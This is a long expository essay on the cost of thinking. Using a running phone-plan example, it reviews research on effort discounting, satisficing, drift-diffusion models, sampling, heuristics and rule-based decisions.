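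These percentages show that many people prefer less effort when they lose nothing by it, but they don't put a price on the effort. Even a very small dislike of switching could lead someone to choose the easier deck most of the time. In *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013) measured the price in dollars, using a method called effort discounting. Participants practised the N-back, a memory task in which letters appear one at a time and participants say whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. They then chose between repeating a harder level for $2.00 and repeating the 1-back for less. The experimenters adjusted the smaller offer after each choice, and after six choices they had an amount at which the person was roughly indifferent between the two.

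On average, adults aged 18 to 30 valued $2.00 for doing the 4-back the same as $0.98 for doing the 1-back, so they would give up $1.02 to avoid the harder task. Adults aged 63 to 88 would give up $1.60. The levels took equally long, so an hourly wage would have paid the same for each. Pay depended on sustained effort, not correct answers, and people still valued offers for the harder levels less after Westbrook and colleagues controlled for accuracy and speed. Some of the $1.02 may still reflect a dislike of failing, since people rated the harder levels as more frustrating and felt they did worse on them.

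A choice between two tasks doesn't show how either of them felt. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) examined feelings in 170 studies, with 358 tasks and 4,670 people in 29 countries. All participants completed the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that asks how much effort a task took and how frustrating it was. Tasks that took more effort were also much more unpleasant, with a coefficient of 0.85 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.96). The pattern was similar for people with and without a university education and for tasks with and without feedback. Of the fifteen characteristics tested, only the region of the study significantly changed the pattern, with effort feeling somewhat less unpleasant in studies from Asia.

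David and colleagues conclude that mental effort is inherently unpleasant. Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, argue that this goes too far. They think the questionnaire's effort question captures how difficult a task was, not how intensely people were thinking. They also doubt that the tasks included thinking that people had started of their own accord, which theories of motivation predict feels better the more absorbed a person is. Their objection seems right for chess and crosswords. It matters less for phone bills, which few people study for pleasure, but it does mean that the price of thinking depends on the person. For someone who enjoys comparing tariffs, the price is lower than the wage and may even be negative.

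It is also unclear whether the methods measure the same thing. Westbrook and colleagues found that people who gave up less money to avoid the harder levels also said they enjoyed demanding thought more in daily life, but the relationship explained only about 10% of the variation. Crawford (2022), in *Aging and the Costs of Cognitive Effort*, similarly found that costs measured in the laboratory help explain how often people do mentally demanding things outside it. However, *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* (2023) compared three laboratory methods, and David and colleagues mention the low correlations between such tasks as a challenge for the field. A person's price for one kind of effort may therefore be a poor guide to their price for another.

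### Fuel or forgone opportunities

Large replications have found little support for one popular explanation of why mental effort feels unpleasant, which is that it uses up a limited store of energy. Resisting a biscuit or concentrating on a dull task would then leave less energy for whatever comes next, an effect that the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues named ego depletion. Thinking about a phone plan would likewise lead to worse decisions later in the day. Many small experiments seemed to support this explanation, but in 2016, 23 laboratories with over 2,000 participants found an effect close to zero, and in 2021, 36 laboratories with about 3,500 participants again found very little effect.

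Thinking does use energy. In *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026) report that the brain uses about 20% of the body's energy but makes up only 2% of its mass. About four fifths of that energy keeps the brain in its resting state, so only about 4% of the body's energy use varies with mental work. Energy use could still help explain why thinking feels effortful. Otto and colleagues discuss a theory that hard tasks feel effortful because they require patterns of brain activity that take more energy to reach and hold. They also describe experiments in flies and mice in which neurons stored long-term memories better after researchers lifted a limit on their energy supply, which suggests that brains save energy even when food is plentiful. The replications count only against the idea of a store that runs down, and a task can use more energy without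 emptying a store.

In 2013 Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed that the feeling of effort tracks an opportunity cost, the value of whatever else the mind could be doing. A person can do only one or two demanding things at a time, so attention spent on a phone bill isn't available for a conversation or a daydream. On this account, the same task at the same wage feels like more effort when the alternatives are better. Reading the small print is harder at a dinner with friends than in an empty waiting room. The theory also explains why people tire of dull work and then happily play a difficult game, which is hard to understand if they have used up a limited supply of mental energy.

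Otto and colleagues cite studies in which opportunity costs partly explained changes in people's effort, fatigue and boredom. But they also point out that if the best alternative to the N-back is daydreaming, it is equally attractive during the 2-back and the 3-back, so both levels should feel equally effortful, and they don't. A defender can reply that the 2-back leaves more attention free for daydreaming than the 3-back does. That may well be true, but the prediction then depends heavily on how the forgone alternative is defined, and Otto and colleagues suspect that the theory leaves too much freedom in defining it.

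The opportunity-cost account explains one finding better than a penalty on information does. If mental effort depended on how much people changed their beliefs, they should find it more tiring to update what they hold in memory than to keep holding it. But Otto and colleagues report that, given the choice, people prefer the task with more updating, which makes sense if holding something in mind keeps other thoughts out. A penalty on information can still account for some avoidance of effort. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) describes a computer model that is penalised according to how far its deliberate responses depart from its habitual ones. The researchers trained it to name the colour of a printed word, which is hard when the word spells a different colour. Like people, the model was slower on such words and chose the version of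 the task that had fewer of them.

These accounts mainly affect what someone deciding whether to keep thinking should add up. If the feeling of effort is the mind's estimate of what else it could be doing, then charging for both effort and forgone activities counts the same cost twice. Adding a charge for effort to the wage has the same problem, because the wage is also a price for the next best use of the time. It is safer to start with what the ten minutes would otherwise have been worth and add only the extra amount the person would pay to spend them on something less demanding. Westbrook and colleagues measured this kind of extra amount, because both of their options took the same time.

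### Separating effort from preferences

If people sometimes put in too little effort to find the option they prefer, their choices are a misleading guide to their preferences. Belzil and Jagelka (2025) estimated the size of this problem in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*. They used data from 1,224 Canadian students in their last year of high school, who each made 55 choices between lotteries for real money. Some choices came in a simple list with an obvious pattern, and others in a more complex list.

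In Belzil and Jagelka's model, the probability that a choice reflects a student's real preference increases with effort and decreases with the difficulty of the task. Effort depends on what the student stands to gain from it. The model can separate effort from attitudes to risk because the lists of choices differ in complexity and stakes. A cautious student should be cautious on every list, while one who has stopped trying will become erratic, especially where the task is hard or little is at stake. They found more mistakes on complex tasks, at low stakes and when students were tired. Students' estimated attitudes to risk explained 75% of the differences in individual choices on the simple list, but only 20% on the complex one.

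Ignoring effort hardly changed the estimates of risk aversion from the simple list, but it biased those from the complex list by about 50% for the median student. Someone who would take the safe lottery nearly every time has many more chances to choose the risky one by mistake than the safe one, so the mistakes don't cancel out. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the person and on the design of the list.

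In *Relating Cognitive Skills and Personality Traits to Economic Preferences*, Chavez Padilla, Feng and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with Chinese schoolchildren. IQ and personality had little direct influence on the children's risk preferences, but strongly affected how noisy their decisions were and how often they guessed. If a child with a low IQ turns down a good bet, this may be poor evidence that the child dislikes risk. But a model that separates noise from preferences doesn't show that the noise was worth tolerating, because that depends on how much effort it would have taken the child to think harder.

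### Inferring the price from the choice

Inferring the cost of thinking from the choice itself can excuse any amount of neglect, because a larger loss only raises the inferred cost. Suppose a person signs a 24-month phone contract without taking the first look at their bills, which would have taken ten minutes and been worth about $105. By this reasoning, ten minutes of thought must cost them more than $105, or $630 an hour, so signing without looking was rational. If the look had been worth $1,000, the same reasoning would put the cost at more than $6,000 an hour.

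Rational inattention can be misused in the same way. In the example with values of 10 and 8, a person who chooses the better option 73% of the time has a κ of 2, one who does so 60% of the time has a κ of about 4.9, and one who does so 55% of the time has a κ of about 10. Every success rate between 50% and 100% is optimal for some κ, so the success rate alone can't show that a person used their attention well. A modeler can explain even a rate below 50% by assuming that the person started with a strong belief in the wrong option.

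The theory can still be wrong about the pattern of choices. Matějka and McKay derive conditions that an experimenter can check without knowing κ. For example, if the consequences of options A and B stay the same while those of C change, the ratio between the chances of choosing A and B should not change. But someone whose choices pass this test may simply be careless, since carelessness could produce the same frequencies as a real cost of thinking.

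A looser version of the trap is to switch between different costs of thinking. If the person values their time at only $18 an hour, a defender of their choice can appeal to the unpleasantness of arithmetic. If they turn out to enjoy arithmetic, the defender can appeal to the other things they might have been doing. Any of these may be a real cost, and a defender has many others to choose from, since theories of limited minds differ greatly, as Ma and Woodford (2020) stress in *Multiple Conceptions of Resource-Rationality*. The explanation is useful only if its author settles on a cost before seeing the choice.

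To measure the price independently, a researcher has to infer it from some other behaviour of the same person. For the phone contract, the researcher could ask how much money the person would want for working out a stranger's bill under two plans. The work is nearly the same, but the result doesn't affect their own spending, so the payment they ask for reflects only the cost of the work. They should be paid for finishing carefully, whatever answer they reach, and should try one bill first so they know what they are agreeing to. To separate effort from time, the researcher could also ask how much they would want for ten minutes of an easy task.

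The price must also apply to the choice in question. Otto and colleagues note that people's ratings of effort, and their choices about it, shift with the surrounding tasks and options, so someone who has just finished a tax return may ask less to deal with a phone bill than on a quiet morning. We may learn little about phone bills from a price for memorizing letters. The best evidence that a measure carries over is that it predicts something new. Belzil and Jagelka found that the effort they estimated from students' choices between two lotteries predicted how erratic the same students were when choosing among several. It also predicted their scores on an international numeracy test that was low-stakes for them. These results support using the measure to describe who tries hard, but it is not a price per minute.

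Hébert and Woodford (2023), in *Rational Inattention when Decisions Take Time*, argue that the time people take to decide is likely to carry information about the cost of a more precise judgement. But a long pause can also mean that the person reads slowly or is thinking about something else. Another check is to hold the cost of thinking constant and see whether people think more when the stakes rise.

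Suppose the person agrees to read the stranger's bill for $4. Then time and effort can't justify leaving their own bill unread, because reading it was worth about $105 and would have taken only about $4 worth of work. They may not have realized that reading it was worth so much, but that would be a mistake about the value of thinking, not the result of a high cost of thinking.

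## Deciding when to stop and which method to use

The stopping rule is to keep thinking while the next step is worth more than it costs, and then take the option that looks best. If each look at an old bill costs $3 and one month's bill is at stake, the person choosing between phone plans A and B should look at one old bill and then choose.

They can do slightly better by seeing the first bill before deciding whether to look at a second. A second look is worth more than $3 if their new estimate puts the two plans within about $4.40 of each other. This happens when the first bill favours B by between $1 and $19, which has about a 15% chance. A single look earns $1.39 after costs, and being ready to take a second adds only about 13 cents, so a person who decides beforehand to look once loses very little.

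Higher stakes justify more looks, but not proportionally more. With a 24-month contract, every look is worth 24 times as much. If each look costs $3, the person should take six, because a seventh would add only about $2.60.

Hardly anyone could work out these figures while choosing a phone plan, so psychologists and economists have studied simpler methods that approximate the stopping rule without requiring a new calculation at every step.

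### Setting the aspiration level

A satisficer takes the first option that meets the aspiration level. In a simple kind of search, the best level follows from the cost of searching. Suppose someone goes through phone plans one at a time. Working out what a plan would save them takes c dollars' worth of time and effort, and they can always go back to a plan they have already examined. The best plan so far saves them R. The next one helps only if it saves more than R, and then it helps by the difference. The better the plan they already have, the less they can expect to gain from another, so there is one value of R at which the expected gain equals the cost:

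**average of (saving − R), counting plans that save less than R as zero = c**

That value is the aspiration level. The person should continue until they have a plan whose value exceeds it.

Suppose savings are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $20. The chance that the next plan beats R is (20 − R)/20, and a plan that beats R does so by (20 − R)/2 on average, so the expected gain is (20 − R)²/40. Setting this equal to c gives R = 20 − √(40c).

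| Cost of examining a plan | Aspiration level | Average number examined | Average saving found | Saving minus cost of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $18.00 | 10.0 | $19.00 | $18.00 |
| $1.00 | $13.68 | 3.2 | $16.84 | $13.68 |
| $3.00 | $9.05 | 1.8 | $14.52 | $9.05 |

The last column matches the aspiration level because a person whose plan is exactly at that level is indifferent between keeping it and continuing to search. If examining a plan cost more than $10, the search would not be worth starting.

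The formula doesn't include the number of plans left to examine, so a person with forty plans left should have the same aspiration level as a person with ten. The level also doesn't fall as the search goes on. Simon's house seller did have to lower his, because he faced a deadline and could not return to an offer he had refused.

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, tested how people search when the experimenter knows which option is best. Students at New York University chose from lists of 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money, each written in words as a string of additions and subtractions. They received the amounts they had chosen in two of the rounds. On average, they missed the best option 38% of the time, and their choices were worth $3.12 (17%) less per round than the best option. With 40 options of seven operations each, they missed the best one 65% of the time.

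A second version of the experiment recorded the search itself. The computer paid 76 students whatever option they had selected at a random moment within two minutes, so it was in their interest to always select the best option they had found so far. Most of them moved from lower amounts to higher ones and stopped once they held more than a certain amount. Assuming one aspiration level for each kind of list, Caplin and colleagues could account for about 86% of decisions to stop or continue when the sums were short and 78% when they were long, compared with 50% if students had stopped at random. Students who found a large amount early also stopped early, so they weren't just searching for a fixed time. About half of the students worked down the screen from the top, and they did worse when the best option was near the bottom.

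These students were satisficing, but their aspiration levels only partly matched the formula. The levels were lower for longer sums, as they should be when each option takes more work, but they also rose with the length of the list. In the version without a time limit, the estimated level for short sums was $10.05 with 10 options and $16.38 with 40. Given how the amounts were distributed, the first level would be optimal if examining an option cost about 32 cents, and the second if it cost about 6 cents. The sums were equally hard on both lists, so a difference in cost can't justify the two levels.

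In the second version, the students should also have lowered their aspiration levels as the two minutes passed, because a new find became less and less likely to affect their pay. Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that they did, and suggest that the students were using a rule of thumb that works adequately in many settings. Such a rule is closer to Simon's satisficing than to the method of Stigler's buyer, who works out the cost and return of each further look.

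People also differ in how high they aim. In *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*, Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006) followed students who were looking for jobs after graduation. Maximizers, the students who generally tried to find the best of everything, got jobs that paid about 20% more than the others' jobs, but they were less satisfied with them and felt worse during the search. The extra pay would make up for many hours of searching, so the time alone can hardly make maximizing a mistake. The case against it has to rest on how the maximizers felt and how long the feeling lasted. The two groups also differed before they began looking, so the comparison can't establish that the longer search caused either the higher pay or the disappointment.

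### Accumulating evidence up to a boundary

An aspiration level suits options that come one at a time. When two options are available at once and the evidence about them is noisy, a person can instead keep a running total of the evidence and stop once one option is far enough ahead. Psychologists represent this process with the drift-diffusion model. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* describes this family of models as one of the main approaches in mathematical psychology.

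The total starts at zero. At each moment the person adds a small piece of evidence, positive if it favours plan A and negative if it favours plan B. On average the total drifts towards the better plan, but noise pushes it in both directions. The person chooses A when the total reaches an upper boundary, and B when it reaches a lower boundary at the same distance from zero. If v is the speed of the drift, s the amount of noise and a the distance to either boundary, then

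**chance of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + e^(−2va/s²))**

**average time to decide = (a/v) × tanh(va/s²)**

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the quantity in brackets grows. A more distant boundary gives more accurate choices but takes longer to reach. Suppose the better plan saves $10 over the whole contract, the drift is 0.5 per minute and s is 1. The last two columns show the average saving minus the cost of thinking time, at two prices per minute.

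| Distance to boundary | Chance of the better plan | Average minutes | Net at 20 cents a minute | Net at $1 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.9 | $7.13 | $6.39 |
| 2 | 88% | 3.0 | $8.20 | $5.76 |
| 3 | 95% | 5.4 | $8.44 | $4.09 |
| 4 | 98% | 7.7 | $8.28 | $2.11 |

If time costs 20 cents a minute, the best of these boundaries is 3. At $1 a minute it is 1, although the person will then choose the worse plan more than a quarter of the time. Moving the boundary from 1 to 2 takes about two more minutes and raises the chance of choosing the better plan by 15 percentage points, which is worth $1.50. The extra time costs about 40 cents at the lower rate and $2 at the higher one, so the move is worthwhile only at the lower rate.

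The boundary should also move during a single decision if the person doesn't know how different the options are. When they know the size of the difference and only have to find out which option is better, the running total contains everything they have learned, and it doesn't matter how long it took to get there. *Optimal Allocation of Time in Risky Choices under Opportunity Costs* gives constant boundaries if the size of the difference is known beforehand, and boundaries that move closer together over time if it isn't. In the second case, the time taken is informative. If the total is still near zero after ten minutes of evidence, the two plans are probably almost equally good, so there is little to gain from finding out which is better.

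Theory gives some reason to expect minds to work roughly like this. Hébert and Woodford showed that a variant of the drift-diffusion model follows from assuming that people gather information continuously while they decide, that gathering it uses resources, and that they use it as well as they can. Whether people set their boundaries well is a separate question. In *Behavioral Time Choices in Speed-Accuracy Trade-offs*, Dzionara and Witzig (2024) point out that most research on trading speed against accuracy concerns perception and movement, with little evidence on more deliberate economic decisions.

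The evidence that does exist is mixed. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2018) found that people made more errors in choices between risky options when the alternative use of their time was more valuable, as they would if they were rationally giving up some accuracy to save time. But Hausfeld and Resnjanskij also acknowledge earlier studies in which people took longest to choose between lotteries that were almost equally good, which is hard to reconcile with their model.

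Oud and colleagues (2016) studied this second pattern directly in *Irrational time allocation in decision-making*. Participants spent too much time choosing between options that were close in value, despite incentives to save time for choices where more was at stake. They used their time better when the experimenters cut them off for taking too long.

A fixed boundary produces this mistake. Suppose someone keeps the boundary at 3 for two plans that differ by only $2, so that the drift is 0.1 a minute instead of 0.5. They now take 8.7 minutes on average and pick the better plan 65% of the time. That gains them 29 cents over tossing a coin, but at 20 cents a minute the time costs them $1.75. They couldn't know in advance how close the plans were, but they could see how long they had been deciding. The cut-off in the experiment depended only on elapsed time, so in principle people could have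 imposed it on themselves.

### When one sample is enough

Some decisions seem to involve hardly any accumulation. A driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel may picture the traffic once, with a jam at the bridge, and take the tunnel. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) call each imagined case a sample. They assume that cases come to mind in proportion to how likely they are given the person's evidence, and that the person takes whichever option is best in most of the cases imagined.

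People's guesses about everyday quantities fit this description. When researchers asked how long a cake would bake in total if it had already been in the oven for 45 minutes, the median answer was close to the best statistical prediction. Individual answers varied much as cakes' real baking times do, as if each person had thought of one cake or a few.

Deciding this way loses less accuracy than one might expect. Suppose a person faces many choices between two options, and the probability that the more promising one is right is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 100%. Someone who always picked the more promising option would be right 75% of the time, and someone who guessed would be right 50% of the time. Someone who relied on one sample would be right 67% of the time, rising to 70% with three samples and 71% with five. The first sample therefore provides two thirds of the possible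 improvement over guessing. The person only has to know which option is more likely to be right, which takes far fewer samples than estimating the probability accurately.

Samples also take time, which the person could spend on the next decision. Vul and colleagues give an extreme example in which a correct choice pays $1, a mistake costs nothing, and a person has 100 seconds. Acting and drawing a sample each take one second. Guessing every time gives 100 choices and about $50. Drawing one sample for each choice leaves time for only 50 choices, so even perfect accuracy would earn at most $50. When mistakes cost as much as correct choices earn, one sample is best if acting takes less than about ten times as long as drawing a sample.

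Vul and colleagues also compared fixing the number of samples in advance with stopping at a boundary. Stopping at a boundary is more efficient, because someone who has planned five samples and sees the first three agree doesn't need the other two. But the best version of each method used similar numbers of samples and earned similar amounts. Similarly, the person with the phone bills does almost as well by deciding beforehand to look once.

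These results apply to someone who makes a stream of small decisions and can use any time saved on the next one. They don't justify imagining a single month of phone use before signing a 24-month contract. The number of samples should rise when more is at stake or when there are more options. With 32 options and samples that take very little time, the best number in Vul and colleagues' calculations was as high as 75. The model also assumes that the samples come from sound beliefs, which isn't true of a driver who remembers one terrible jam on the bridge and pictures it every time.

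People seem to put in more thought when it matters more. Vul and colleagues reanalysed 25 experiments in which people predicted which of two outcomes would come next. They used how often people chose the likelier outcome to estimate the number of samples behind each prediction. These estimates had a correlation of 0.61 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.81) with the amount a better strategy would have earned. The experiments differed in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than raising the stakes within one experiment would give, and it supports only the direction of the adjustment, not its size.

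### Matching the method to the choice

Besides deciding how long to continue with one method, the person can switch to another. In *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993), Payne, Bettman and Johnson argued that people choose among methods by weighing effort against accuracy, and that the best method depends on the problem. They measured effort by counting elementary mental steps.

A computer simulation tested several methods of choosing between randomly generated gambles. Accuracy was scored from 0% for picking at random to 100% for always picking the gamble with the highest expected value. When a gamble's possible outcomes were about equally likely, a method that ignored the probabilities and added up the payoffs scored about 90%. When one outcome was much more likely than the rest, this method scored only about 67%. A method that compared the gambles only on their most likely outcome showed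 roughly the reverse pattern, scoring about 90% when that outcome was much more likely than the rest, with less than half the steps needed to calculate every gamble's expected value. Under severe time limits, the full calculation did badly because it was unfinished when time ran out. Elimination by aspects, which drops every option that fails a standard on the most important feature and then moves on to the next feature, worked better in those cases.

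The phone plans show why the results depend so much on the problem. The three plans differ in four features, such as the monthly fee and the data allowance. If the features vary independently along bell curves and are on comparable scales, a method's accuracy equals the correlation between its score for a plan and the plan's true value. For a method that uses a single feature, this correlation is the feature's weight divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a method that uses only the feature with the largest weight has an accuracy of 0.4/0.548, or 73%.

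| Method | Steps | Accuracy with weights of 40, 30, 20 and 10% | Accuracy with weights of 70, 15, 10 and 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh every feature | 35 | 100% | 100% |
| Add up the features with equal weights | 23 | 91% | 69% |
| Compare the most important feature only | 5 | 73% | 97% |

Suppose the full calculation would bring in $10 more than a random pick, and each step costs 10 cents. With the more even weights, the full calculation is worth $6.50 after costs, weighting all features equally is worth $6.83, and using the single feature is worth $6.80, so the two shortcuts are nearly equal. With the uneven weights, the single feature is worth $9.16 and is clearly best. But if $100 is at stake and the weights are fairly even, the full calculation is worth $96.50 and the single feature about $72.50. A person can often choose a method without running them all first, by considering only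 how much is at stake and whether one feature matters far more than the others.

When Payne, Bettman and Johnson watched people choose between gambles on a computer, the participants worked faster and skipped some of the information under mild time pressure, and changed methods when the pressure increased. It is harder to predict which method someone will use in a new situation. Lieder and Griffiths complain that researchers have proposed so many heuristics that it is often difficult to say which one a person will use or how well it will work.

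A person choosing among three plans can make the choice easier by comparing two and then comparing the winner with the third. *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once* (2026) argues that this can be more accurate than comparing all three together, assuming people attend more carefully to two options than to three. Suppose someone has a 70% chance of properly attending to each plan. The chance of attending to all three at once is 0.7³, or 34%. Two comparisons in pairs require four acts of attention, which lowers the chance to 0.7⁴, or 24%. Pairs do better only if the chance of attending to each plan rises to about 77% or more when people compare two at a time. The paper cites evidence that people do attend better to pairs, but Caspari and colleagues (November 2026) found that splitting a menu into pairwise choices did not help.

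Caspari and colleagues also found that people reversed about one choice in six when they reconsidered. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) examined people's choices from overlapping menus of knitted clothes. With four dresses, 70% of 277 people made choices that fitted a single ranking, compared with 50% of 336 people with five ponchos. The poncho experiment also had more menus (16 rather than 11), which gave people more chances to be inconsistent.

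A reversal or inconsistency doesn't always mean that someone thought too little. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) asked people which principles of rational choice they accepted, had them choose between gambles, then let them revise anything that conflicted. Among the cases with a clear interpretation, about 30% of the violations were mistakes and 70% were intentional. More thought would have corrected the mistakes but been wasted on the intentional violations. And a person who reverses a choice between two nearly equal dresses loses very little either way.

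### When a simpler rule is more accurate

Gigerenzer argues that a simple rule can sometimes predict better than a complex one, which psychologists call a less-is-more effect. He therefore objects to what we have assumed so far, that a simpler method saves effort but loses some accuracy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces part of the evidence to Robyn Dawes, a psychologist who studied simple formulas for prediction in the 1970s. One of his formulas predicted whether a couple was happy by subtracting how often they fought from how often they had sex. Of thirty happy couples, only two fought more often than they had sex, while all twelve unhappy couples did. Dawes claimed that such formulas come close to statistically optimal ones with much less work. Gigerenzer's research group later found cases where simple formulas do better. When the sample was small, counting the features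 in favour of each answer predicted new cases more accurately than linear regression, which calculates the weights that best fit the sample.

The explanation is that a rule fitted to past cases can go wrong in two ways. It may be too simple to represent the real pattern, so that it would be off even with unlimited data. This error is its bias. It may also depend too much on the accidents of the particular sample, so that another sample would have led to a quite different prediction. The spread of these predictions is its variance. On average,

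**squared error of prediction = bias² + variance + variation that no rule could predict**

A more complex rule usually has less bias and more variance. Suppose a person wants to predict their data use for each month of next year. A simple rule predicts their overall monthly average every time. A more complex rule uses a separate average for each calendar month, so the prediction for December comes only from past Decembers. Say the true monthly levels vary around the overall average with a standard deviation of 1 gigabyte, and use in any single month varies randomly around that month's true level with a standard deviation of 2 gigabytes.

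The monthly rule has no bias, but with one year of bills each prediction is based on a single month, so its variance is 2² = 4. The overall average ignores the seasons, which gives it a squared bias of 1, but it uses all twelve months, so its variance is 4/12 = 0.33. More years of bills reduce the variance of both rules and leave the bias unchanged.

| Years of bills | Error of the monthly rule | Error of the overall average |
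|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 1.03 |

The figures are in squared gigabytes and leave out the variation that neither rule could predict. For the first three years, the person predicts better by ignoring the seasons. From the fourth year on, the monthly rule is more accurate, and they have to decide whether the improvement is worth the extra arithmetic. If the months differed by 3 gigabytes instead of 1, the squared bias of the overall average would be 9, and the monthly rule would be more accurate from the first year.

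Simple rules therefore tend to predict better when a person has few past cases, when those cases are noisy and when the pattern that the rule ignores is weak. They do badly when they ignore a strong pattern, as the overall average would for someone who streams films all winter and spends the summer without a phone. Simsek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, studied rules that rely on one piece of information, rules that consider several in order, and rules that count them equally. They found that people or machines using such simple rules can learn a good deal from only a few examples. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no single simple rule did well on every standard data set, although for almost every data set some simple rule did, so the person still has to find the right one.

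The objection is correct about the two rules it compares, but a person who could think without effort or limit would not have to use either. They could start from the overall average and move each month's prediction a little way towards that month's own record. In the example, with one year of bills, the best adjustment is about a fifth of the way and gives an error of about 1.12, lower than both rules. To make it, the person has to know or estimate how much the months really differ, then do twelve more sums. The overall average is more accurate and less work than the monthly rule, but compared with the adjusted prediction it is again slightly less accurate and much less work.

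## Judging rules over many choices instead of one choice at a time

Suppose someone is choosing between phone plans A and B, and each look at an old bill costs them $3. If the choice covers only one month, they are right to stop after one bill, because a second look is worth $1.19. But suppose they have no contract, so they face the same choice every month for two years, and their new bills don't show what the other plan would have cost. If they judge each month separately, they will skip the second look 24 times for the same reason. Yet they only need to take it once, because the result is as useful in the last month as in the first. The second look is worth about $28.50 as part of a rule for all 24 months.

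Each decision to skip the look seems correct, but together they cost the person about $25. The mistake is comparing the full cost of the look with only one month's benefit. Even someone who has put it off for most of the two years should take it if at least three months remain.

Comparing phone plans once is enough only if the result carries over to later months. If the person's phone use changed so much that a different plan was cheaper each month, a comparison would help for only one month, and they would have to compare plans again each time.

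### When a fixed rule beats a fresh decision

Judging a rule over many choices can also favour thinking less. Suppose that over the years shops offer a person a hundred extended warranties at $50 each. Ninety-five are worth only $20 to this person, so buying one loses $30. The other five are worth $90, so buying one gains $40. The person can refuse them all, or think about each offer for five minutes and judge it correctly nine times in ten. If the person's time is worth $18 an hour, thinking about each offer costs $1.50.

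| Procedure | Lost by missing good warranties | Lost by buying bad ones | Cost of thinking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every warranty | $200 | $0 | $0 | $200 |
| Decide afresh each time | $20 | $285 | $150 | $455 |

The fixed rule gets all five good warranties wrong but still does much better than judging each warranty separately. This would be true even if thinking took no time or effort, because there are so many bad warranties that a 10% error rate leads to nine or ten bad purchases.

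This is consistent with the earlier result that thinking that takes no time can't make choices worse on average, because that result assumes people give each new judgement the weight it deserves. Of the fourteen warranties that look good after five minutes' thought, only four or five are good, and buying all fourteen loses about $7.50 per warranty. A person who knew this would refuse even the ones that looked good, just as the rule does. Deciding case by case would beat the rule only if they were right more than 93% of the time, or more than 98% after counting the time spent.

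### Entering the long-term costs

Many of a rule's drawbacks appear only after someone has followed it for a while, and it isn't always obvious whether to count them under the quality of the choice, the cost of thinking or later costs.

A small error can become expensive when someone repeats it by following a rule. *On Having Enough Socks*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, borrows an example from the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who drank two litres of Diet Coke a day and had never tried a generic cola. Gwern imagines someone who drinks one can a day, at $1 for Diet Coke and 75 cents for the generic. Switching to the generic would save $91 a year, and all the future savings together are worth about $1,871 today if they are discounted at 5% a year. If the person already knows that the generic is just as good, the quality of each choice should already reflect the 25 cents lost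 on that can, so adding the $1,871 as a later cost would count the same loss twice.

If they have never tried the generic, they may not like it, so the expected cost of never trying it is the chance that they would like it times what they would then save, minus the price of the trial. With a 20% chance, that is about $373. A trial can costs 75 cents, so it is worth buying if the chance is above 0.04%, or one in 2,500. (Gwern gives 0.013%, which fits a trial costing 25 cents.) The $1,871 saving assumes a lifetime of drinking cola, but the trial would be worthwhile even for someone who planned to give it up in a year.

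Other habits go wrong so gradually that nothing prompts a person to reconsider them. Gwern ran out of socks by losing them one at a time, and no single loss was reason enough to go shopping. In a poll of Gwern's Twitter followers, 37% of about 1,100 people said they didn't have enough socks, as did about 16% of some 600 people in two other surveys. People who bought socks less often were more likely to be short of them. Gwern's solution was to add clothes to a yearly inventory of possessions, so that the date would prompt a review. Ten minutes a year adds $3 to the cost of thinking, which is easy to justify if the review catches even one habit like the cola. Gwern also suspects that many apparent cases of the sunk-cost fallacy are habits of this kind. Students who stay on the wrong degree course may simply never have spent five minutes considering leaving, rather than overvaluing the money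 they have spent.

A person who always relies on a rule may also get worse at deciding without it. If someone who hasn't compared tariffs for years needs twenty minutes for a comparison that used to take ten, each later comparison costs $3 more, which counts against the rule. The evidence for this effect is thin. In a comment on jimrandomh's post, a reader, ChrisHibbert, compares reasoning to a muscle that grows stronger with use, but offers no measurements. It seems safer to count this cost as zero unless a person has noticed their own skill fading.

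Irreversible outcomes need more care, because an average can hide them. If a rule carries a 1% chance of disaster each time, following it a hundred times carries a 63% chance of at least one disaster. Signing loans without reading them may save twenty minutes each time and do no harm for years, until the person loses their home because of one. The expected loss from such an outcome is its probability times everything it takes away, including the later choices the person will no longer have. Averaging over a hundred choices overrates the rule if the person is likely to lose everything on the fortieth. Repeated gambles with one's wealth raise the same problem, which matters for loss aversion.

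Rules also affect what other people expect. In *Rule Rationality*, Heller and Winter (2015) give an example with two equally likely games. In each, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. They get 9 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing, while the other gets 9.5 in the first game (a Prisoner's Dilemma) and 8.5 in the second (a Stag Hunt).

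Players who decide game by game will not cooperate in the first game, because refusing gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. They get 1 there and at most 9 in the second game, an average of at most 5. Players who ignore the difference between the games and always cooperate get 9 every time. If one of them switched to always refusing, that player would get 9.5 in the first game and 8.5 in the second, which still averages 9. Refusing only in the first game would give a higher average, but the player would have to start telling the games apart, and the other player would see this and stop cooperating altogether.

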